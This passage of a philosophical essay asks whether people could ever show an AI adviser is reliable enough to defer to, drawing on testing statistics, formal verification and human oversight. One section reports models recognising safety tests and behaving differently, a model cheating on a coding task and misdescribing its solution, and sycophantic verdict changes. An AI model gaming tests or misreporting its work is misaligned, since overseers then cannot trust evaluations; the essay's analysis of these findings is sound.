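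Chance determined which side each advocate argued, so a judge unaffected by the quality of the advocacy would side with each advocate about half the time. Across all pairings, the stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, faced the weakest, GPT-4o, it won 63 percent of cases before the least persuadable judge and over 90 percent before the most persuadable.

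Even without an answer key, we can use these figures to estimate a judge's minimum error rate. Assume that each case has one correct outcome, whoever argues it, as premise 4 requires. In 100 trials, the stronger advocate will be on the correct side in about 50, and a judge that was always right would pick that advocate only in those 50. If the stronger advocate wins 63 trials, it was on the wrong side in at least 13 or so of them, and if it wins 90, in at least 40 or so. The least persuadable judge in that pairing was therefore wrong at least about 13 percent of the time, though nobody can say in which cases.

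Suttle and Lillis don't draw this conclusion. They chose cases on which competent experts disagree because such cases have no uncontroversial answer. Someone who thinks either side could properly have won can reject the assumption, and with it the idea that a judge could be "always correct" about these cases. A supporter of the argument for deference can't easily reject the assumption.

The researchers also reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order, which should make no legal difference. The winner changed in 11 percent of trials for the steadiest judges and 58 percent for the least steady. Whenever the winner changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, again assuming there is a correct one, so even the steadiest judges were wrong in at least about 5.5 percent of their verdicts across both runs.

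Tests like these can show that an adviser isn't perfect, but they can't prove that it is. A judge that always ruled for the party whose name came first in the alphabet would be unaffected by advocacy or the order of the arguments, but it would be useless. In the experiment, the judge that advocates swayed least, a small model called GPT-5-nano on its minimal reasoning setting, also changed its verdict 58 percent of the time when the order changed. Suttle and Lillis suspect that it resisted the stronger arguments because it couldn't tell which ones were stronger.

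They tested this by letting the judges decide each case without any arguments and then showing them an argument for the opposite verdict. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict about 80 percent of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 10 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, reached the opposite verdict in 11 percent of trials when it saw only the new argument. When it also saw its own earlier verdict, so that the argument looked like a user disagreeing with it, the figure rose to 55 percent. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with the person they are talking to. If a judge tests an AI by arguing with it, the AI may therefore agree with her just to be agreeable.

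Some of the persuasion was probably legitimate, because the AI judges seem to have responded partly to legal substance and not only to style. In further trials, an advocate that had seen the arguments from the real case faced the same model without them. The better-informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, though the differences were small.

The study also had two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and choose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, when they would have agreed on about 90 by chance, which is a problem for Volokh's panel. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, though the AI judges consistently did. Retired judges might agree more often than two graduates, and a panel of ten would average out some of the noise. Still, if experts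 can barely agree on which argument is more persuasive, it will take many opinions to tell a very good AI judge from a decent one.

The headline of Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* goes further than the evidence. Suttle acknowledges that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable in similar situations, since finding out would mean experimenting on judges. Good barristers presumably charge high fees because they sometimes win cases that others would lose, which suggests that human judges can be swayed too. Most of the models tested date from 2025, and the 15 disputed appeals are not typical of most court work.

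Volokh's article suggests a way to address the concern about fairness that Suttle raised with Legal Futures, that persuadable judges favour whoever can afford the best advocate. Volokh expects AI judges to make human and AI brief-writers largely unnecessary, because a program that can write the best opinion for every possible result doesn't need anyone to supply the arguments. A court could have the same system prepare both sides of every case, so that a tenant without a lawyer would get as good an argument as her landlord. Equally good arguments wouldn't make the verdicts correct, since some wrong results are easier to defend than the right ones.

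### Safety research with and without a score

AI safety research is a useful comparison because some of its questions have clear standards and others have fuzzy ones. Suppose an AI agent is trying to make a small language model less sycophantic, and researchers have a test that counts how often the model gives in to a user who is wrong. The agent can try a method, run the test and see whether the number goes down. If its best method lowers the number further than any human researcher's does, everyone can see that it did better, whatever they think of its ideas.

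*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two proposals for safety research. There was no existing score for the proposals, so the researchers had to build an answer key from expert opinion, which took a lot of work.

Baig and colleagues first had a language model write the proposals. Safety researchers then gave each one an overall score from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before these discussions, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better an estimated 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. Afterwards, estimated agreement was 68 percent among the judgments they still felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with estimated agreement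 of 77 percent.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the key on 60 percent of the pairs. Because there were so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, and almost all the results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Inventing a method and comparing two proposals are different tasks, so differing results on them don't quite show that AI is good at tasks with clear standards and bad at judgment. A score also gives the inventor an advantage unrelated to judgment, because an agent that can measure its results can try a hundred ideas and keep the one that works. Someone choosing between two proposals on paper can't test them this way.

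The 60 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because it measures agreement with researchers who often disagreed with one another. A model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong, as the perfect adviser did before Volokh's panel. That probably isn't what happened here, but the score alone doesn't rule it out. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had been able to form a considered opinion.

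*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a major conference. Its answer key comes from the scores that reviewers gave the papers for soundness, so the standard is still expert opinion. Researchers can go beyond opinion by carrying out the proposed projects and seeing which ones produce something. This is expensive, and people can argue about what counts as a good result, but it eventually provides some of the answers. With the burglar's sentence, we can later learn facts such as whether he reoffended, but people still have to decide how much those facts matter.

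Another option is to grade an AI's moral reasoning instead of its answers, as *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, proposes. This is attractive when nobody agrees on the answers. Examiners already mark philosophy essays this way, and can give the same grade to a student who defends eating meat and one who condemns it. A grader could check whether the AI noticed that the burglar had children, whether it treated similar offenders alike, and whether its conclusion followed from its reasons.

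But Singer and Korsgaard would both get excellent grades for reasoning, and when they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Good grades would therefore give our judge a reason to read the AI's analysis of the burglar's case, especially if it regularly noticed things that she and her colleagues had missed, but they wouldn't establish that eighteen months was the correct sentence.

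## Whether perfect reliability could be shown in advance

Suppose people had an answer key and could score every answer the adviser gave. They might have a book that lists the correct sentence for every burglary, or a hospital might use the adviser only on scans, where a pathologist eventually settles each case. A high score would still not be enough for Premise 2, which requires people to know that the adviser is *always* right, including about scans that nobody has taken yet. They could try to establish this by testing the adviser or by proving mathematically that it can't go wrong.

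### What a faultless record shows

Suppose the adviser reads 1,000 scans and gets them all right. Its failure rate may be zero, but an adviser that gets one scan in 10,000 wrong would also have about a 90 percent chance of reading all 1,000 correctly, so this record is little help in telling the two apart.

To see which failure rates a record does rule out, suppose that the adviser gets each scan wrong with probability *p*, and that its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance of *n* correct answers in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly dismiss any value of *p* that would produce such a good record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that survives is the one for which

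(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, if an adviser reads n scans without a mistake, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 faultless scans, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Lowering the limit to one in a million requires about three million scans without a mistake, or about 4.7 million if the adviser makes one. A health service that takes 10 million scans a year could do all this testing and still have an adviser that gets 10 of them wrong every year.

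Drug companies use the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a drug may have a side effect that nobody suffered in the trials, and that companies use 3/*n* as the upper limit on its frequency. The paper also warns that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is. The rule can likewise overstate the adviser's failure rate, since 3/*n* is the highest rate consistent with its record and the true rate may be far lower.

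The rule doesn't give the probability that the adviser's next answers will be correct. For that we need a starting view of how good it is. Someone who knows nothing about the adviser might treat every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next *m* answers are all correct, after *n* correct ones, is then

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 1,000 correct answers, the next one is 99.9 percent likely to be correct. But the chance that the next 1,000 are all correct is just over 50 percent, and for the next 9,000 it is 10 percent. A faultless record of any length gives only about an even chance of another faultless run of the same length.

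That starting view is a little unfair to the adviser because it spreads the probability so evenly that a failure rate of exactly zero gets none, so no evidence could ever support perfection. Suppose someone instead gives the adviser a 1 percent chance of being perfect and spreads the other 99 percent evenly over the possible failure rates. After 1,000 correct answers, the chance that it is perfect rises to about 91 percent, and after a million, to 99.99 percent.

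This supports premise 2 only if the alternatives to a perfect adviser are bad. Most of the imperfect advisers in that spread make mistakes often, so the tests quickly eliminate them. An almost perfect adviser is much harder to rule out. If we start with even odds between a perfect adviser and one that errs once in 10 million answers, a million correct answers raise the chance of perfection only from 50 to about 52 percent. For any finite record of correct answers, an adviser with a low enough failure rate would probably have produced the same record. Testing can make perfection likely, given favourable assumptions, but it can't provide the complete certainty people would need to believe the adviser's most surprising answers.

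Testing can, however, show perfect reliability when there are few enough possible questions to check them all. A machine that adds two whole numbers below 100 can face only 10,000 different sums, so a person could check every one. If the machine always gives the same answer to the same sum, a perfect score shows that it is perfectly reliable. Scans and burglaries can't be checked this way because nobody can list every possible case.

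### A million years of testing

Engineers who build aircraft controls have already faced this difficulty. Their software might have to run for ten hours with no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check this by running the software until it failed. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure is too little evidence for a good estimate.

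Software's faults are there from the first day, because it doesn't wear out as an engine does. In one sense, then, a program is simply correct or incorrect. Butler and Finelli explain that its failures still look random because a bug has no effect until the inputs that trigger it happen to occur.

They also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one earlier experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after testers removed one bug, and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after they removed six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after they removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

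Another shortcut is to build several systems separately and let them vote. If three advisers are each wrong once in 1,000 answers, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together only once in a billion. Butler and Finelli object that separately written programs may not fail independently, and that experiments can't confirm independence at such low failure rates. If 1 percent of each adviser's mistakes come from something all three share, such as the same mistaken textbook, they will all be wrong together at least once in 100,000 answers, 10,000 times as often as if their mistakes were independent. Since developers train large language models on much the same text, some overlap seems very likely.

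The paper's results for slow systems are the most encouraging for supporters of the argument. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but a court might ask its adviser for a sentence once an hour. If a computer can run each test case in a tenth of a second, it can run years of an adviser's normal work in a day. Butler and Finelli calculated the average time to the first failure at various speeds, keeping the requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour periods.

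| Inputs in normal use | Average test time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They warn that the table is optimistic, partly because slower systems usually take longer over each answer, and partly because somebody has to check each answer. For an adviser on sentencing, the checking would take most of the time. Checking three million answers at ten minutes each would occupy about 250 people full time for a year, even if they could look up the correct sentences in the book.

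Littlewood and Strigini examined the same problem in Britain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they thought that their basic message still held. They denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. Computers had become so much faster that engineers could simulate far more tests, so the doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment and the answer key were completely trustworthy.

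A perfect adviser loses marks wherever the answer key is wrong, as it did when Volokh's panel judged it. If the key is wrong in one of every 1,000 cases, the adviser will appear to make about 3,000 mistakes in three million tests. To verify perfection by counting mistakes, people would first need an answer key that had itself been verified as perfect.

### When future cases differ from the tests

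The rule of three also applies only if the tests are a fair sample of what the adviser will face later. Tests on three million scans of adults provide little evidence of its reliability on newborn babies. Three million burglary cases that a computer generated from 1,000 templates may provide little more information than 1,000 cases, because an adviser that can handle one version of a template can probably handle the rest.

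An adviser that passes its tests can start failing more often if rare cases become common. Suppose it always misreads scans of patients with a particular implant, which only one patient in 10 million has. Three million test scans would probably include none of these patients (the chance is about 74 percent), so the adviser could finish with a perfect record and a certified failure rate below one in a million. If the implant then becomes popular and one patient in 100 has it, the adviser will misread one scan in 100. That is 10,000 times the certified limit, even though the adviser hasn't changed.

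People can also deliberately make future cases differ from those tested. The litigants Volokh describes would look for a phrase that tips an AI judge in their favour, and would therefore try the unusual inputs that a random sample leaves out. Even honest lawyers would write differently once they knew they were writing for an AI judge.

A supporter can reply that we have the same problem with people. A surgeon who trained on adults may one day have to operate on a child, yet we license her without requiring three million operations first. This is a good argument for using an imperfect adviser, but it doesn't help show that an adviser is perfect, because nobody claims that a licence shows a surgeon is perfect.

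### Thompson's moonrise

Testers can try to think of unusual cases and simulate them. Henry Thompson, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (1985) that this isn't enough to show that a system is reliable. He asked what it would take to let a machine act without supervision, as we let qualified doctors and pilots do. At the time, planners were discussing computers that would launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, where a realistic field test is impossible.

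His argument concerns the *specification*, which states what a system should do for each combination of certain features of a situation. When engineers build a simulator to test the system, they describe the simulated world using the same features. If they left something that matters out of the specification, it is missing from the simulator too, and the system still passes. So simulation can show that a system meets its specification, but not that the specification covers everything relevant.

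Thompson's example of a machine we can safely leave alone is the thermostat. It switches the heating on or off according to the temperature, and it is obvious that almost nothing else matters to that decision. If it goes wrong, the house gets cold.

His example of a machine we can't leave alone is an early-warning radar. Thompson recounts in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* that on 5 October 1960 the station at Thule in Greenland reported that a missile attack on the United States was under way. Officers at the North American command centre took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon. On Thompson's account, nothing had broken, but the designers had not allowed for anything other than a missile appearing where a missile would.

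Ordinary software fails in the same way with less at stake. Thompson describes a billing program that charges each customer for the units used since the last payment. If a customer has used none, it sends a bill for £0.00. The program is following a sensible rule exactly, but nobody thought about that case. A company can correct such a mistake when a customer complains, but nobody would be left to correct it after a missile launch.

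One answer to Thompson is to test the system on recordings instead of simulations. A few months of real radar data would include many moonrises, even if the designers hadn't thought of them. This is a good way to find cases the designers overlooked, but the problem of rare cases remains because they may not occur during the recording period. Recordings also can't show how people would have reacted to the system's decisions.

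A bigger change since 1985 is in the kind of program. Thompson had in mind *expert systems*, for which engineers wrote down the rules and the features those rules referred to. He thought such programs lacked general intelligence, the ability to notice when something normally irrelevant matters in a particular case. Nobody gives a large language model a fixed list of features. Asked about a burglar, it might well mention his sick mother even though nobody wrote a rule about mothers. So Thompson's argument no longer shows that the machine must miss whatever its designers missed. It still applies to the tests, because somebody has to write them and decide what counts as passing.

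Thompson anticipated machines with general intelligence, and thought they created a paradox. A machine would need to be able to cope with the unexpected before we could trust it by itself, but no examiner can reliably test that ability. Examiners mostly don't try to test it in people. Law examiners, for example, test knowledge of law and assume that the candidate knows what a house is and would notice if the defendant fainted. Thompson concluded that the only test we could trust is the one people face, which is to pass as human in ordinary life. Even passing that test would be evidence only that a machine was about as dependable as a person, and people can also overlook events such as a moonrise.

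### Proving it instead

A proof can cover infinitely many cases, which seems to be what premise 2 requires. For example, testers can try a number-sorting program on only some lists, but a mathematician can prove that it puts every list in ascending order.

A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that discards the numbers and returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. For sorting, this omission is easy to see and repair. Thompson accepted that engineers might one day prove beyond doubt that a system meets its specification, but objected that they would still have to show that the specification is the right one.

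The most ambitious attempt to extend proof to AI is *guaranteed safe AI*, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which supplies a proof, open to inspection, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

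For an AI that controls a diabetic's insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to food, exercise and insulin. The specification might be that the chance of a dangerous drop in blood sugar on any day stays below one in a million. The verifier would then check a proof that the pump's settings keep the chance that low for every meal and every amount of exercise the equations allow, which are more cases than any amount of testing could cover.

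But the proof shows that the pump is safe only if the equations are accurate. If they leave out how a failing kidney slows the removal of insulin, a pump that has been proven safe may still kill a patient. This is the same problem as in Thompson's moonrise example, but here the error is in the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, and that our models of things like human bodies aren't detailed enough, nor our measurements precise enough, for such proofs to establish safety in the real world.

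Supporters can partly answer this by saying that the model doesn't need to be exact. It can allow for a wide range of kidney function, and the pump can switch to a simple backup or call a nurse when readings fall outside anything the model predicts. That should work quite well for a pump, which has one job and a few sensors. The more a system is allowed to do, the harder it is to find a range that is certain to contain the truth but narrow enough for the system to do anything useful.

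Another objection is that nobody can prove much about a large neural network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a method for proving facts about neural networks, and applied it to experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each of these had 300 artificial neurons, whereas language models have billions of adjustable weights. But the programme doesn't require anyone to understand the network, because the network could propose a plan for the pump along with a proof that the plan is safe, and the verifier would only need to check the proof.

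The hardest part for an adviser on moral and political questions is writing the specification. It is easy to state precisely that blood sugar must stay above a certain level, but much harder to state precisely what makes a criminal sentence just. A committee could agree on a formula covering the value of the stolen goods, previous convictions and so on, and then prove that the AI always applied it. That proof would not make critics of the formula any more inclined to accept the sentences.

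The programme also aims at safety, which is a weaker property than correctness. An adviser that refused to answer any question would never give harmful advice, and engineers could probably prove this easily. Even if guaranteed safe AI succeeded completely, it would show only that certain bad things won't happen, or will happen very rarely, and the adviser could still be wrong about a great deal.

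Work on the idea has continued. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency allotted £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build an AI that estimates how likely another system's action is to cause harm, so that people can block the action if the risk is too high. Probabilities suit a world that we can't model exactly, but they don't provide the certainty that makes proof attractive.

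Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. They suggested treating the work of proving a program correct as evidence for a *probability of perfection*. An engineer who has proved a short program correct, checked the proof and reviewed the specification might say that she is 99 percent sure the program will never fail. That is different from saying that it fails once in 100 runs, and it may be the closest anyone can honestly get to premise 2.

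### Answers that come with a proof

Proof writing has improved more since 2024 than any other part of this programme. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about the mistakes AI makes on easy questions, also mentions two computer-checkable results on very hard problems. One is AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in the proof language Lean 4.

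In a language like Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes every step of a proof in a form that a small program, the *kernel*, can check against the rules of logic. If one step in 100,000 doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof, whether it came from a famous professor or from a machine that is nearly always wrong. If an AI produces 100 attempted proofs and 99 are invalid, the kernel rejects those 99 and the mathematician keeps the valid one.

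The AI's reliability therefore no longer matters, because the check applies to this answer rather than its source. Nobody needs three million faultless trials, or any track record at all. A mathematician who accepts the theorem may not follow the proof, and so may not understand *why* the theorem is true, but she is trusting the kernel rather than deferring to the AI. The kernel is small enough for experts to examine line by line, and it has been tested on thousands of other proofs.

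She does have to read the statement of the theorem carefully. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. If she leaves out the word "positive", the AI can refute the statement in one line with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the kernel will accept the refutation. This is the problem of specification again, but it is much more manageable here, because a theorem's statement is often short even when its proof runs to hundreds of pages, and mathematicians already agree about what whole numbers are.

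If every answer could be checked like this, people would accept the adviser's answers because they had checked them, and the argument for deference would hardly be needed. Some practical questions are fairly similar, such as whether a school timetable gives any teacher two classes at once. The radiologist's question is different, since no rule of logic leads from the pixels to the word "malignant", and the judge's question is even less like mathematics. Success in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how far we could trust the same machine elsewhere. A machine that is wrong 99 times in 100 can still do excellent work in Lean, because Lean rejects the wrong proofs, but a judge who asks it about the burglar has no such way to separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

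### Counting coffee mugs

Current systems are far from faultless, even on questions with undisputed answers. Kelly and colleagues, at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and tested 18 models on them.

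The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and across the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8 percent. Part of the drop is expected because the chance of at least one mistake grows with each attempt. An adviser that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time and 100 in a row only about 5 percent of the time. An average that would be excellent on an exam can therefore be far too low for a hospital that reads 100 scans in a morning.

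These percentages overstate how often the models fail in everyday use. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, and 73 percent of the remaining wrong answers involved seeing, where models are known to be weaker. Someone who uses a model only for text would probably see fewer errors. Difficult cases are still a fair test of perfect reliability, since one wrong answer is enough to refute it.

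The results also create a problem for exams in general. Examiners can safely assume that a person who can prove a hard theorem can also count mugs, so they don't test it. Thompson noticed the same assumption in the training of doctors and judges. The assumption fails for models, which succeed at tasks that few people can do and fail at some that nearly everyone can. A tester therefore can't assume that a model that passes at one level of difficulty would pass everything easier. And because a model may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, even a complete list of questions, like the 10,000 sums, would have to be asked more than once.

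### When a system can recognise a test

All of this assumes that an adviser behaves during tests as it does in real use. That assumption is becoming less safe for language models, which sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. This would matter less if people could reliably catch a model misbehaving in real use. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release testing that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening.

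An adviser that always answers honestly and one that answers honestly only when the question looks like a test would both pass every test that looks like one. More tests of the same kind can't tell them apart, just as easy moral questions couldn't tell a correct adviser from one that reports majority opinion. The rule of three still holds, but it gives an upper bound only on the failure rate in tests.

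In the worst case, only the tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests count. If it recognised 90 percent of three million tests, 300,000 would be left, and the upper limit on its failure rate in real use would rise from one in a million to one in 100,000. That calculation is probably too pessimistic. A model can suspect that it is being tested without being convinced, and can behave the same way regardless. If it had the same suspicion just as often in real use, the tests would still be a fair sample. Evidence that a model suspects a test is therefore a reason to check whether the suspicion changes its behaviour, but doesn't show that it does.

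Experiments on whether AI models behave the same way in tests as in real use have given mixed answers. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

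The results of a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong appear to conflict with those of Hsu and Arnesen. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a coding task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 percent against 53). The post describes the results as very tentative, after a couple of days' work. The conflict may also be smaller than it appears, because the added line reveals that the task is a test and suggests that the test is about conduct rather than coding ability.

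The same post shows how an answer key could end up wrong. Fable 5.2 did so well on a wider set of tasks that peralice at first thought the grader had mislabelled the few attempts it marked as cheating. A closer look showed that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. A hastier tester would have recorded those attempts as honest.

Tests make models look more dangerous than they are if the models do worse in tests than in real use, as in OpenAI's study, and safer if they do better. For premise 2, the direction of the difference hardly matters, because a tester can't use the failure rate in tests to estimate the rate in real use without first measuring the difference. Measuring it takes observations from real use, which nobody has in advance.

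Testers can try to make tests harder to recognise, for example by mixing old cases with new ones so that our judge's adviser can't tell whether a burglar is awaiting sentence or served it years ago. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment among the company's methods, along with monitoring during training and actual use. Disguise should work well on a system that is bad at spotting it, but an idealised adviser that could answer any question correctly could presumably always tell whether it was being tested.

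## Deferring to an adviser that can fail

A supporter who can't show that any adviser is perfect may reply that an adviser only needs to improve on human judgment. Suppose judges get the sentence wrong in 10 of every 100 burglary cases, and an AI gets it wrong in 1. A country that turns the AI down because it isn't perfect will hand out 9 avoidable wrong sentences for every 100 cases. Practical Ethics quotes a version of this reply from Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official. She said that people are horrible at deciding who should live and who should die, and that if computers turn out to do it better, the real question will be whether we can ethically *not* let them. McEvoy's duty to consult also requires only a system that is better than ministers.

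Much of the original argument still holds after this change. A doctor who reads 70 of 100 scans correctly should still follow an AI that reads 90 correctly, unless she can tell which ones it got wrong. But an adviser can be better than people on average and still be worse in cases that people could identify. Suppose a hospital takes 900 scans of adults and 100 of newborn babies. Its doctors misread 10 percent of both, which makes 100 mistakes. The AI misreads 1 percent of the adults' scans and 30 percent of the babies', which makes 39. The hospital would make fewer mistakes by following the AI than by following its doctors, but it would make the fewest, 19, by using the AI for adults and the doctors for babies.

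If an adviser can fail, somebody has to keep looking for exceptions like this, and needs the power to change the arrangement when one turns up. Nobody would gain anything by looking if the adviser were perfectly reliable.

### Kuflik and background oversight

Arthur Kuflik, a philosopher at the University of Vermont, gave the fullest account of how responsible people should treat a machine that is better than they are but can still fail. In *Computers in control* (1999), which Weckert reprinted in *Computer Ethics* (2007), he granted for the sake of argument that computers might be more reliable than any human decision-maker. But he assumed they would remain fallible, because he couldn't see how fallible people could ever have enough reason to believe they had found an infallible mechanism for basic moral decisions.

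He holds that deferring to greater expertise, whether human or machine, is compatible with moral autonomy. Nobody is the best judge of everything, and a person who deliberated about every choice would have no time for anything else. She can rely on someone else's judgment as long as she is prepared to justify doing so. She keeps control of her life by watching for signs that something has gone badly wrong and by occasionally reviewing the whole arrangement.

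Kuflik compares deferring to a fallible adviser with seeing a doctor. A patient who takes the pills his doctor prescribes hasn't abandoned his judgment, because he would stop if she turned up drunk or prescribed something bizarre. The patient keeps *background oversight*, a readiness to review an expert's performance from time to time and withdraw the authority given. Kuflik thinks people can't reasonably give up this oversight, and he traces the opposite view, that the greatest expert deserves unconditional obedience, as far back as Plato.

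Kuflik is more flexible about whether people should be able to overrule single decisions. A pilot shouldn't take over from a reliable autopilot just because he is bored or thinks he could save 5 percent on fuel. But if the plane is about to fly into a mountain, Kuflik thinks it would be foolish for the pilot to do nothing because the computer is generally more reliable than he is. A computer can be more reliable overall without being more reliable in every situation that people can recognise. A sceptic might say that with such a good autopilot, the pilot is more likely to be hallucinating than the computer is to be wrong. Kuflik answers that the airline could require a second crew member to agree before anyone takes over, and that if everyone on board can see the mountain, a fault in the program is the better explanation.

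Kuflik allows that people may do better without an override in rare cases, and that Moor's cars might be one. He doubts that he and Moor really disagree, since both would keep the duty of review.

He argues that background oversight should be compulsory because anyone qualified to assess a system, and entitled to assign it a task, must also be qualified to review its work and responsible for ending the arrangement if it goes wrong. He makes an exception for people whose own faculties have since declined, but that exception may come to cover many people. The radiologists who first approve an AI have read thousands of scans unaided. Thirty years later, their successors may never have read one without it, and may be unable to tell whether it is still reliable enough to use.

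Kuflik warned that if people rely on computers so heavily that they lose touch with the human experience behind the programs, they magnify their own fallibility instead of reducing it. In an example he takes from the engineer Henry Petroski, engineers who calculated stresses by hand had time for only so many calculations, so they made structures stronger than necessary. Software lets engineers design every beam to the lightest weight that will hold. But if an engineer makes a mistake when she describes the structure to the program, and she has no feel for the structure herself, she is unlikely to notice anything odd about the results, and the structure has less spare strength to make up for the error.

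A software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to give a patient in Texas a fatal overdose of radiation. When he cried out in agony, a technician reportedly denied that the machine could have burned him. Kuflik concludes only that the staff should have been ready to believe the patient and switch the machine off, not that they should have given the radiation by hand.

All of this depends on the machine being fallible, since there would be no point in reviewing an adviser that everyone knew to be perfect. Kuflik has another objection that doesn't depend on errors. He imagines a program that works out exactly what your mother would like for her birthday, then orders and pays for it. He thinks this would miss much of the point of giving a present, just as having a program solve your crossword would miss the point of doing one. He even wonders whether a decent person's task is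 to live honestly, justly and kindly, rather than to produce morally perfect machines that perform morally perfect deeds. The examples are convincing, but they are poor guides to sentencing or surgery. Your mother will probably forgive a badly chosen present and may even be touched by it, but a patient has no similar reason to be pleased that a surgeon did without the better adviser.

### Why oversight gets harder as the adviser improves

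People are bad at watching for rare failures. *Automation complacency* is the tendency to stop checking a machine because it has worked so far. In an early experiment, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. They were substantially worse at catching the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it changed every ten minutes. In his dissertation, Nathan Bailey found that operators trusted a system more as it became more reliable and monitored it less well as their trust grew.

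The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in 1983. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An operator's skills also fade when she no longer uses them. And if an employer has brought in a computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it makes little sense to ask a human to judge which of the computer's decisions to accept.

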